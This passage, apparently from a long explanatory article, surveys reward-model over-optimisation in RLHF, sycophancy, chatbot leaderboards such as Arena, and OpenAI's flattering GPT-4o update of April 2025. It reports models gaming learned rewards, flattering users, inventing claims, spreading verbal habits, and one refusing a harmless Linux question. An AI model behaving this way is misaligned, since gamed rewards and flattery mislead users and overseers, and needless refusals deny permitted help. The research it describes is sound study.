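Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, roughly ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. But when the team plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. A policy can also move far from its starting point without changing either score. KL is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods.

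### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward explains some of the shortfall but not the decline. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in true quality. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, so optimising the score further never lowers average quality.

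Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may have learned to give longer answers higher scores without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They link the coefficient c mainly to this kind of failure. Errors that act like noise instead affect a, making the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

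Length can also mislead the learned reward, even when no answers are extreme. Informative letters tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality in the data, but padding a letter does not make it more informative. A policy trained on that correlation writes longer letters with little improvement in quality.

These results do not cover a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to do that, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones. Current models are far more capable, so the 2022 coefficients are not a sound basis for deciding how far to optimise one against a learned reward.

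### Larger reward models and stronger penalties

Larger proxy reward models gave later and higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, a barely changed with the proxy's size while c fell smoothly, so a larger proxy mainly slowed the decline. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

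These remedies bring small gains for the extra data and computing power they require. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the training data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The remedies also improve only how well the reward model predicts labellers' preferences, so a larger model can reproduce the labellers' liking for the invented job more faithfully.

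In experiments by Gao and colleagues, most of which used no KL penalty, adding one did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, so the effect resembled stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which made the apparent progress more misleading. Gao and colleagues cautioned that other training settings might change this result. Lambert partly disagrees, writing that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, and calls the penalty the main control developers use in practice.

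Stopping training early is still valuable if the developer knows when to stop. A developer who relies on human labellers has to pay them for new judgements during training to find out. A strong penalty chosen in advance avoids that cost but may prevent improvements that people would have liked.

### Whether a simulated judge can stand in for people

In 2023, Lambert objected in his newsletter, Interconnects, that public research on over-optimisation relied on simulated reward models, which would never be as good as the ones used to train GPT-4 and Claude. Schulman, however, was fairly convinced by the curves.

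Researchers usually defend using a gold model by pointing out that it is much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the real gap between human preferences and a reward model, since those preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Ackermann and colleagues give the same reason. The set-up is a fair way to study how a small model fails to copy a more complex one, but it treats the gold model's mistakes as correct. If a confident false claim raises both scores, the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another. Real quality could therefore start to decline before the gold score does.

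The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were also always consistent, unlike people's. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of them at random and using the resulting reward models for best-of-n. Over-optimisation appeared at 25% and was worse at 35%. Random mistakes make the problem worse, but Gao and colleagues' results show that it can occur without them.

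Later experiments with a different judge or method found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

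In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to four billion. They wanted to know how far a given number of comparisons allows a developer to go. Their theory treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N such draws improves only as the square root of log N. The KL budget K sets a separate limit on how selective the policy can be. The largest possible gain therefore grows roughly as

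√( min( log M, K ) )

Under this formula, a million comparisons can support a gain only about 41% larger than a thousand can. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Training that stops short of the justified KL misses possible improvements, and training that goes past it risks over-optimisation.

The team tested the data part of the formula by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and finding the best gold score each could reach. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these scores, even when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. A straight line in M fitted badly, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. But the gold scores again came from a model, and the team selected or reweighted sampled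 answers instead of training a policy.

There is less evidence from people, but it agrees with the simulations. It includes the judgements of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers and a check that Lambert describes from Anthropic's 2022 work on a general assistant. Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It trained the policy against one model and used the other as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. The test model could expose errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not labellers' errors common to both halves. Together, these results make it hard to dismiss the rise and fall as an artefact of simulation, but no public formula predicts where the peak will occur for a commercial chatbot.

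### Fresh comparisons and cautious rewards

Gao and colleagues also worked out what repeated rounds of fresh comparisons and retraining should achieve if each round behaves like the first. Dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds

c × d × log k

to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The coefficient a does not appear, so fresh comparisons should do nothing about errors that behave like noise.

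*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge, collecting new preferences on 1,000 instructions each round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

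These models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the proxies, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a large chatbot. But new comparisons directly address the mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and the answers it scores. They cannot correct a mistake that labellers keep making. If labellers cannot check the applicant's history, for example, ten rounds of comparisons would still train the reward model to treat the gallery job as an asset.

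An ensemble is a cheaper defence because it needs no new labels. The developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. If one model happens to give a strange answer a high score, another will probably give it a low one. Wolf and colleagues note that ensembles had brought limited improvements in earlier work, which is why they also tried the lowest score. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will tend to agree about anything that labellers consistently preferred, such as flattery, so an ensemble offers little protection against it.

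Too much caution can also lower the gold score. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assumed that the true rewards could differ from the learned ones by up to a set amount. A standard cautious method optimises for the worst reward a policy could get within that range. Its gold score peaked at 0.79, well below the 1.20 of ordinary PPO. Their alternative minimises regret, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for whatever the true rewards turn out to be. In practice, this adds a bonus for high-scoring answers the policy rarely gives, which keeps the policy from concentrating on one of them. With this bonus, GRPO peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 without it. The gold judge was again a model.

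Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty restricts the policy too much because it acts on the probability of every token. They trained a reward model to compress each answer into a small set of numbers, keeping what helps predict the preferred answer and discarding the rest. In this compressed form, over-optimised answers were far from the fine-tuned model's usual answers. The team penalised that distance instead, and used the share of outliers as a warning that training should stop. This could catch repetitive or bizarre text. Flattery is harder to catch, because if labellers prefer it, it helps predict their choices, so the reward model isn't trained to discard it.

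### Which habits grow

A habit can spread without any fall in the reward model's accuracy. The condition that Shapira and colleagues proved, a positive correlation between the behaviour and exp(r/β), comes from a formula that also gives the size of the change. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Under the best policy, the average of g is the reference model's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference model's own average of g leaves

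change in the behaviour = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, taken over the reference model's answers.

We can check this with the three cover letters. Suppose the third answer, instead of inventing a job, agrees with the applicant that her clumsy draft is already perfect. It keeps its reward of 2 and its starting probability of 0.10. At β = 1, Z is 2.15 and the average of g × exp(r) is 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. The covariance is 0.74 − 0.10 × 2.15 = 0.52, and dividing by Z gives 0.24. The flattering answer's probability therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.34, as in the earlier table.

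Under weak optimisation, only the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers matter. Strong optimisation depends more on the best-scoring answers of each kind, so the effect on how often the model agrees can reverse. For example, suppose half of the reference model's answers are corrections that all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of them score 0 and 10% score 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, and at β = 4 their share falls from 50% to 48%. At β = 1 it rises to 70%, because stronger optimisation heavily favours the few agreeing answers that score 4. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would have concluded that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

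Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

The team then applied best-of-n to a separate model's answers. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others, so the first measurement predicted the direction of change in a model it was not based on. The percentage is less informative about ordinary use, because the team had instructed a model to write the agreeing answers. The percentage also means that the reward favoured correction on most of these prompts, where optimising it would make a chatbot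 more truthful.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is β log(A/B), where r is the reward before the penalty, A is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and B is the same average over the other answers. In the letter example with β = 1, this penalty is log(7.39/1.57), or 1.55. It lowers the flattering answer's reward to 0.45 and keeps its probability at 0.10. The tightened letter's probability rises to 0.52, so the policy still improves.

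The calculation assumes that a developer can tell when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty also only keeps agreement at the reference model's level, so if that model was already sycophantic, the trained model will be too.

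### The goblins

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of a verbal habit that had spread through its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The optional Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

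Investigators compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This matches the pattern in Shapira and colleagues' formula, where a feature associated with high reward becomes more common. OpenAI does not say how it built this reward, which may have come from human comparisons, a language model following written instructions or something else. The case therefore shows what a flawed proxy reward can do, but it isn't clear evidence about labellers' tastes.

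During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. The formula cannot account for this because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real chatbot uses one network for all of them. OpenAI suggests that the habit then grew stronger because answers from reinforcement learning went into the examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

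OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered mentions of them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. Correcting a reward stops it from reinforcing a habit again, but does not remove examples of the habit already in the training data.

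## How chatbot quality is measured

A developer can detect over-optimisation only by comparing the reward with another measure of quality. Five kinds of measure are common, and they capture different senses of a good answer.

| Measure | How it works | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind side-by-side votes | People compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them | Which answer they like at once |
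| Language-model judges | Another model compares or grades the answers | What people would probably like, or whether an answer meets written criteria |
| Live tests on users | A developer gives two versions to different groups of users and compares what they do | Whether people find the chatbot useful or pleasant enough to keep using |
| Expert review | Specialists take time to check answers | Correctness and usefulness for the task |
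| Task benchmarks | Software marks answers to a fixed set of questions | Correctness, where a question has a known answer |

These measures rarely cover a long enough period to show whether advice left people better off. The man with the café plan could vote for the answer that called it inspired, and he would count as a satisfied user in a live test that ended before his first rent bill.

### Voting on Arena

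Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes were used to train one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence it.

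Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests, so they know things that hired labellers don't. The museum shop applicant would recognise the invented job, but she would be no better than anyone else at checking an answer about inheritance tax.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about software. More than 1,000 were only a greeting, and voters still named a winner in 79% of those comparisons. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

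Arena filters out some of this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site limits how many votes it keeps on frequently repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

### From votes to ratings

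Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which also underlies reward models. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, whereas Arena gives each chatbot a single rating across all prompts, including poems, tax questions and Python errors. Arena ratings share the limits of reward scores, so a gap between two ratings shows how often people prefer one chatbot to the other, which may be a poor measure of how much better it is.

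Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, set out the scale. If R is a chatbot's rating, then

P(A beats B) = σ( (R_A − R_B) × ln 10 / 400 )

| Gap in Arena rating | Share of votes for the higher chatbot | Same gap on a reward model's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 0.06 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 400 | 91% | 2.30 |

The software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each chatbot, and so does a vote for "both are bad", so two terrible answers affect the ratings in the same way as two equally excellent ones.

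A new chatbot can be rated without votes against every rival, because gaps between ratings can be added together, just as gaps between reward scores can. Arena (2026) lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes.

Small gaps between ratings mean little. Sample output from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, gives OpenAI's o3 a rating of 1,079.4 and a version of GPT-4o 1,078.1. At that gap, o3 would be expected to win 50.2% of votes between the two. Their uncertainty intervals, each about 13 points wide, overlap almost completely.

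The fit can also correct for known biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had handled the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula, so that these extra wins no longer raise a model's rating.

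### Length, bold text and style control

Arena handles style in the same way. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced style control, which adds four features to the fit: length, headers, bold text and list items. For each feature, the software divides the difference between the two answers by their total. For length, a 300-token answer compared with a 100-token one gets (300 − 100)/(300 + 100), or 0.5. The software then puts these numbers on a common scale and estimates how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The adjusted rating is an estimate of how a chatbot would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. It has been the default view since May 2025.

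According to coefficients Arena published in 2024, being one standard deviation longer than the opposing response raised a response's odds of winning by 28%, equivalent to 43 extra rating points. A lead of one standard deviation in list items was worth about five points. On difficult prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o.

Style control can change which chatbot ranks highest. Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same pretrained model into a chatbot. Over four days, people compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same model. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, ranging from 57% when the answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Before adjustment, NVIDIA's chatbot had the highest rating, at 1,182, and the best of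 the agents' chatbots had 1,161. With style control, the two were level at 1,094 and 1,095.

Whether style control removes a bias or part of the quality depends on why people prefer longer, formatted answers. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings can help a reader find the right paragraph. But bold text adds no information, and a developer can train a chatbot to use it without improving anything else.

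Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined the question using 137,293 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. They measured only the text each model had written by the time of the vote. A one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature they included. This fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they also included length and language. Because bold text usually appears alongside other features, none of these figures isolates its effect. Varied vocabulary had the strongest stable association with winning, at 17% higher odds.

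The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live Compar:IA site has its own control for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting for style brings the ranking closer to measures that do not depend on votes, as it should if style were only a bias. Among 38 models that also appeared in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of benchmark results, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, though all these changes were small enough to be chance. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was in the index, so this comparison does not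 show whether their large moves were right.

One reason the adjustment may not help is that higher-rated models tend to format their answers more, so removing the effect of formatting also removes some of the evidence that they are better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and note that separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to such an experiment by rewriting answers to add features, including extra length and lists. Raters slightly disliked the added features, which suggests that such features win votes on Arena partly because better answers tend to have them. The study did not test bold text.

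### Where similar models break the formula

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one rating per chatbot is enough to predict every pairing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Based on the two versions' results against the same other models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 should beat the eight-billion-parameter one 60.3% of the time. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them.

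The economist Gerard Debreu described a similar problem in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between a symphony and a folk song mostly expresses a taste for one kind of music. That taste doesn't favour either of two recordings of the symphony, so a small difference in the playing can decide the choice. Two versions of a chatbot likewise share much of their tone and layout, so the better one beats the other more often than its rating suggests.

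Bakshi and colleagues measured this with a number k that multiplies the log-odds predicted from the ratings. For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition.

| Relationship between the models | k, 2023–2024 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same developer | 1.12 | 1.17 |

At k = 1.37, a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%. k would be that high if voters' incidental reactions to two versions of the same model had a correlation of about 0.47 and their reactions to unrelated models were uncorrelated. The 2025 dataset had a thirteenth as many votes, so each of its figures is uncertain, but together they also differ from what the standard formula predicts by more than chance would explain.

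The leaderboard hardly changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for this error, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. No model moves more than three places. The error matters more to a developer who uses the ratings to check whether a new version beats the old one, because the ratings make the two look too similar. Asking people to compare the two versions directly avoids the problem. In the team's simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points.

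Reward models might have the same fault. They are often trained on pairs of answers from the same policy, which are at least as similar as answers from two versions of a chatbot. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. They found k = 1.17 for pairs from the same policy, but the effect did not appear when they used only the training portion of the data. They treat the question as open.

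### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could remove to change the top-ranked model. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted all the ratings again.

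In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two, or about 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 had been just ahead of a version from November 2023. In the two removed votes, the November version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without those defeats it came first. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

| Votes or games | Number to remove to change the leader | Share |
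|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, language-model judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench, language-model judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This is a worst-case test. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect, and the two leading models were already nearly tied. The result is good reason to ignore a small lead at the top of the table, but it does not cast doubt on a 100-point lead. The basketball figure also shows that close rankings of strong competitors are fragile in general, even when nobody disputes who won each game.

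Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute MT-bench's robustness to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert raters. It also has only six models, so its robustness may simply reflect larger gaps between them.

### Voters who become harder to please

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether people's standards had changed instead. They used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, such as a dated release of GPT-4. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

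Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.63 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and several measures of difficulty. Turnover among voters does not fully explain it either, because people who voted over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023, when there were far fewer votes, the stronger model's share fell at first and then levelled off.

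Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024 were for "both are bad", even though the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model in May 2023. Voters' standards had risen about as fast as the models improved.

The records contain no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters wanted more or had become better at spotting faults. They identified voters by network address, which can cover several people. Still, the contrast is large enough to favour comparisons over absolute ratings when a developer combines data from different years, because a thumbs-up from 2023 and one from 2024 may reflect different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old models in the pool as a fixed reference. For 18 models, subtracting the trend in votes on other models' pairs reduced the average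 monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can grade thousands of answers without waiting for volunteers. According to Bakshi and colleagues' summary of earlier work, strong models agree with people's preferences about as often as people agree with one another, but they favour answers in particular positions and of particular lengths. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the effect of position. Bakshi and colleagues also tested four judges themselves and estimated that up to 7% of a judge's choices were random.

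Judges can rank whole chatbots well. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested their ten chatbots on WildBench and Arena-Hard, in which a judge grades answers to realistic requests. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.95 and 0.85, respectively, with the ranking from human votes before style control. But the median length of a chatbot's answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the same votes, so a judge that did little more than favour long answers would also have ranked these chatbots fairly well.

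Ranking chatbots correctly is also easier than choosing correctly between two answers, because many of a judge's mistakes cancel out over a thousand prompts. So a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may not be reliable enough to reward individual answers in training.

How well language-model judges match people depends on the question. Jung and colleagues had three language models decide whether answers about political and historical disputes took a side or presented several views. Three people labelled 278 of the same answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' majority verdict matched the people's at 0.73, while the three people matched one another at 0.58. Majority verdicts contain less individual error, so this comparison makes the models look somewhat better than it should, but they were clearly usable for this task.

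Huang, Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference between leaderboards based on human votes and those based on language-model judges' verdicts in how sensitive they were to the removal of a few comparisons.

### Benchmarks, experts and what users do

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on taste, but they can penalise things that no user would care about. One of the ten chatbots in *RSI Arena* scored 2.3% on a set of difficult science questions because it left out the required final line, "Answer:" and a letter, in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. Another had the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but came eighth with voters. It had learned to reason at great length, and in 8.6% of its Arena answers it reached the length limit before replying.

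Overall performance on 12 benchmarks correlated with people's votes on the ten chatbots at 0.73. For the two mathematics competitions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.30, neither distinguishable from chance with so few models. Someone who wants a chatbot for everyday questions would learn little from its results in these competitions.

Experts with enough time can catch what voters miss, such as the errors in assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked. But expert time is expensive, and MT-bench's 80 questions cover a much narrower range than the requests on Arena. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that seem most expert. Arena selects these prompts by their depth and specificity and does not check the voters' qualifications.

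Live tests record what people do rather than what they say they prefer. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. A download is better evidence of usefulness than a vote, because the user presumably wants the file. Other behaviour, such as return visits, is more ambiguous. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that affirmed them, so a developer who measured return visits would have counted its flattery as an improvement.

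Behaviour also needs interpretation before it can be scored, and the first attempt may be wrong. Agent Arena's measure of steerability originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit, while one that made many had many chances to earn it. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge.

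### What votes measure well

Votes work best when chatbots differ clearly and the aim is to rank them by how much users like the complete answers they get to their own questions. Different groups of voters produce similar rankings. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the unadjusted rankings of 49 models on both Compar:IA, which collects French-language votes, and Arena, a worldwide site, and found a correlation of 0.79.

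Votes also partly reflect correctness. Jung and colleagues took 2,143 mathematics questions from Arena for which two language models agreed on whether each answer was right. In 23% of cases, only one of the two answers was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Voters tended to choose the wrong answer on complicated formulas and precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts. In another 67%, both answers were correct, and voters still picked a winner more than half the time. Even on mathematics, therefore, much of the voting depends on how a chatbot explains its answer.

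A rating applies only to the version that people voted on. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents private testing and selective reporting of scores.

The overall ranking can also be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. None of the eight Claude models in Jung and colleagues' data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

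## When training and evaluation share the same error

Suppose the developer checks the chatbot trained on the museum shop letters by showing its letters to new people, who know no more about the applicant than the labellers did. They will probably like the invented job too. The reward and the win rate both go up, while more applicants get letters that include false claims.

An evaluation can expose a fault in the reward only if the evaluation doesn't have the same fault. If both depend on what people approve of after a quick look, the evaluation can show an improvement when the chatbot hasn't improved.

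### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are made up. Every answer has a true quality Q. The reward is Q + E and the evaluation score is Q + F, where E and F are errors. Q and E each have a variance of 1, everything follows a normal distribution, and neither error depends on quality.

The reward then has a variance of 2, so one standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. A developer who chooses answers one standard deviation above the average gains 1.41 points of reward. Half of the reward's variance comes from quality and half from error, so on average only 0.71 of those points are quality. The gain on the evaluation is

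0.71 × ( 1 + Cov(E, F) )

If the two errors are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the evaluation shows the true gain of 0.71. If the covariance is 0.8, the evaluation shows a gain of 1.27, which overstates the true gain by 80%.

The variance of F does not appear in the formula. An evaluation with large errors of its own is still right on average, and the developer can make it more precise by collecting more ratings. If F had a variance of 4, the average score of 1,000 answers would have a standard error of about 0.07. But more ratings do not reduce the error that the evaluation shares with the reward, so a result based on a million votes can still be wrong.

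Shared error can also make a developer choose the worse of two models. With a covariance of 0.8, answers with one more point of E have 0.8 more points of F on average. Suppose one update raises quality by 0.5 and leaves E unchanged, while another lowers quality by 0.2 and raises E by 1. The second update scores higher on both the reward (0.8 to 0.5) and the evaluation (0.6 to 0.5).

### Objective mismatch

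Three numbers can diverge, although developers often assume they move together: the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices, the reward during training, and the finished chatbot's results in evaluations. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this problem objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn to predict their surroundings and then plan with those predictions. The most accurate predictions overall don't always lead to the best plans, because a task may depend on a few details that barely affect average accuracy.

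In RLHF, measures of success can disagree in three ways. A reward model can be accurate but poor to train on, as Razin and colleagues later showed. It can also predict its own labellers' preferences well but reward the wrong things for the chatbot's eventual users. And a policy can earn more reward while its evaluation results stall or fall. Lambert and Calandra think this last mismatch contributes least to the problem but is the easiest to see, because a developer can plot reward against evaluation results during training.

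They give the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (just stop) a Linux process. They also criticise the habit of treating a rising reward as proof that the model is improving. Developers of large models spend extra computing power searching for stable training runs in which the reward keeps going up, and this makes a mismatch more likely.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it is most useful as a warning against substituting one of the three numbers for the others. DPO removes one of the gaps by merging the reward model and the policy, but the developer still has to find out whether the resulting model is good.

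An error shared by training and evaluation is harder to notice than a mismatch between them, because the reward and evaluation scores still agree. Lambert and Calandra recommend holding one part of the process fixed while studying another, because otherwise reward, evaluation and preference data can become "contaminated with each other". For instance, a team might adjust its reward until raters like the answers, then choose evaluations that agree with those raters. The reward and evaluation scores would then correlate well even if the raters were wrong.

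### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users' feedback can also favour agreeable answers.

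OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not say what the main signal was or publish tests that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed.

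Before the launch, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a live test on a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The company's usual measures in these tests are thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style.

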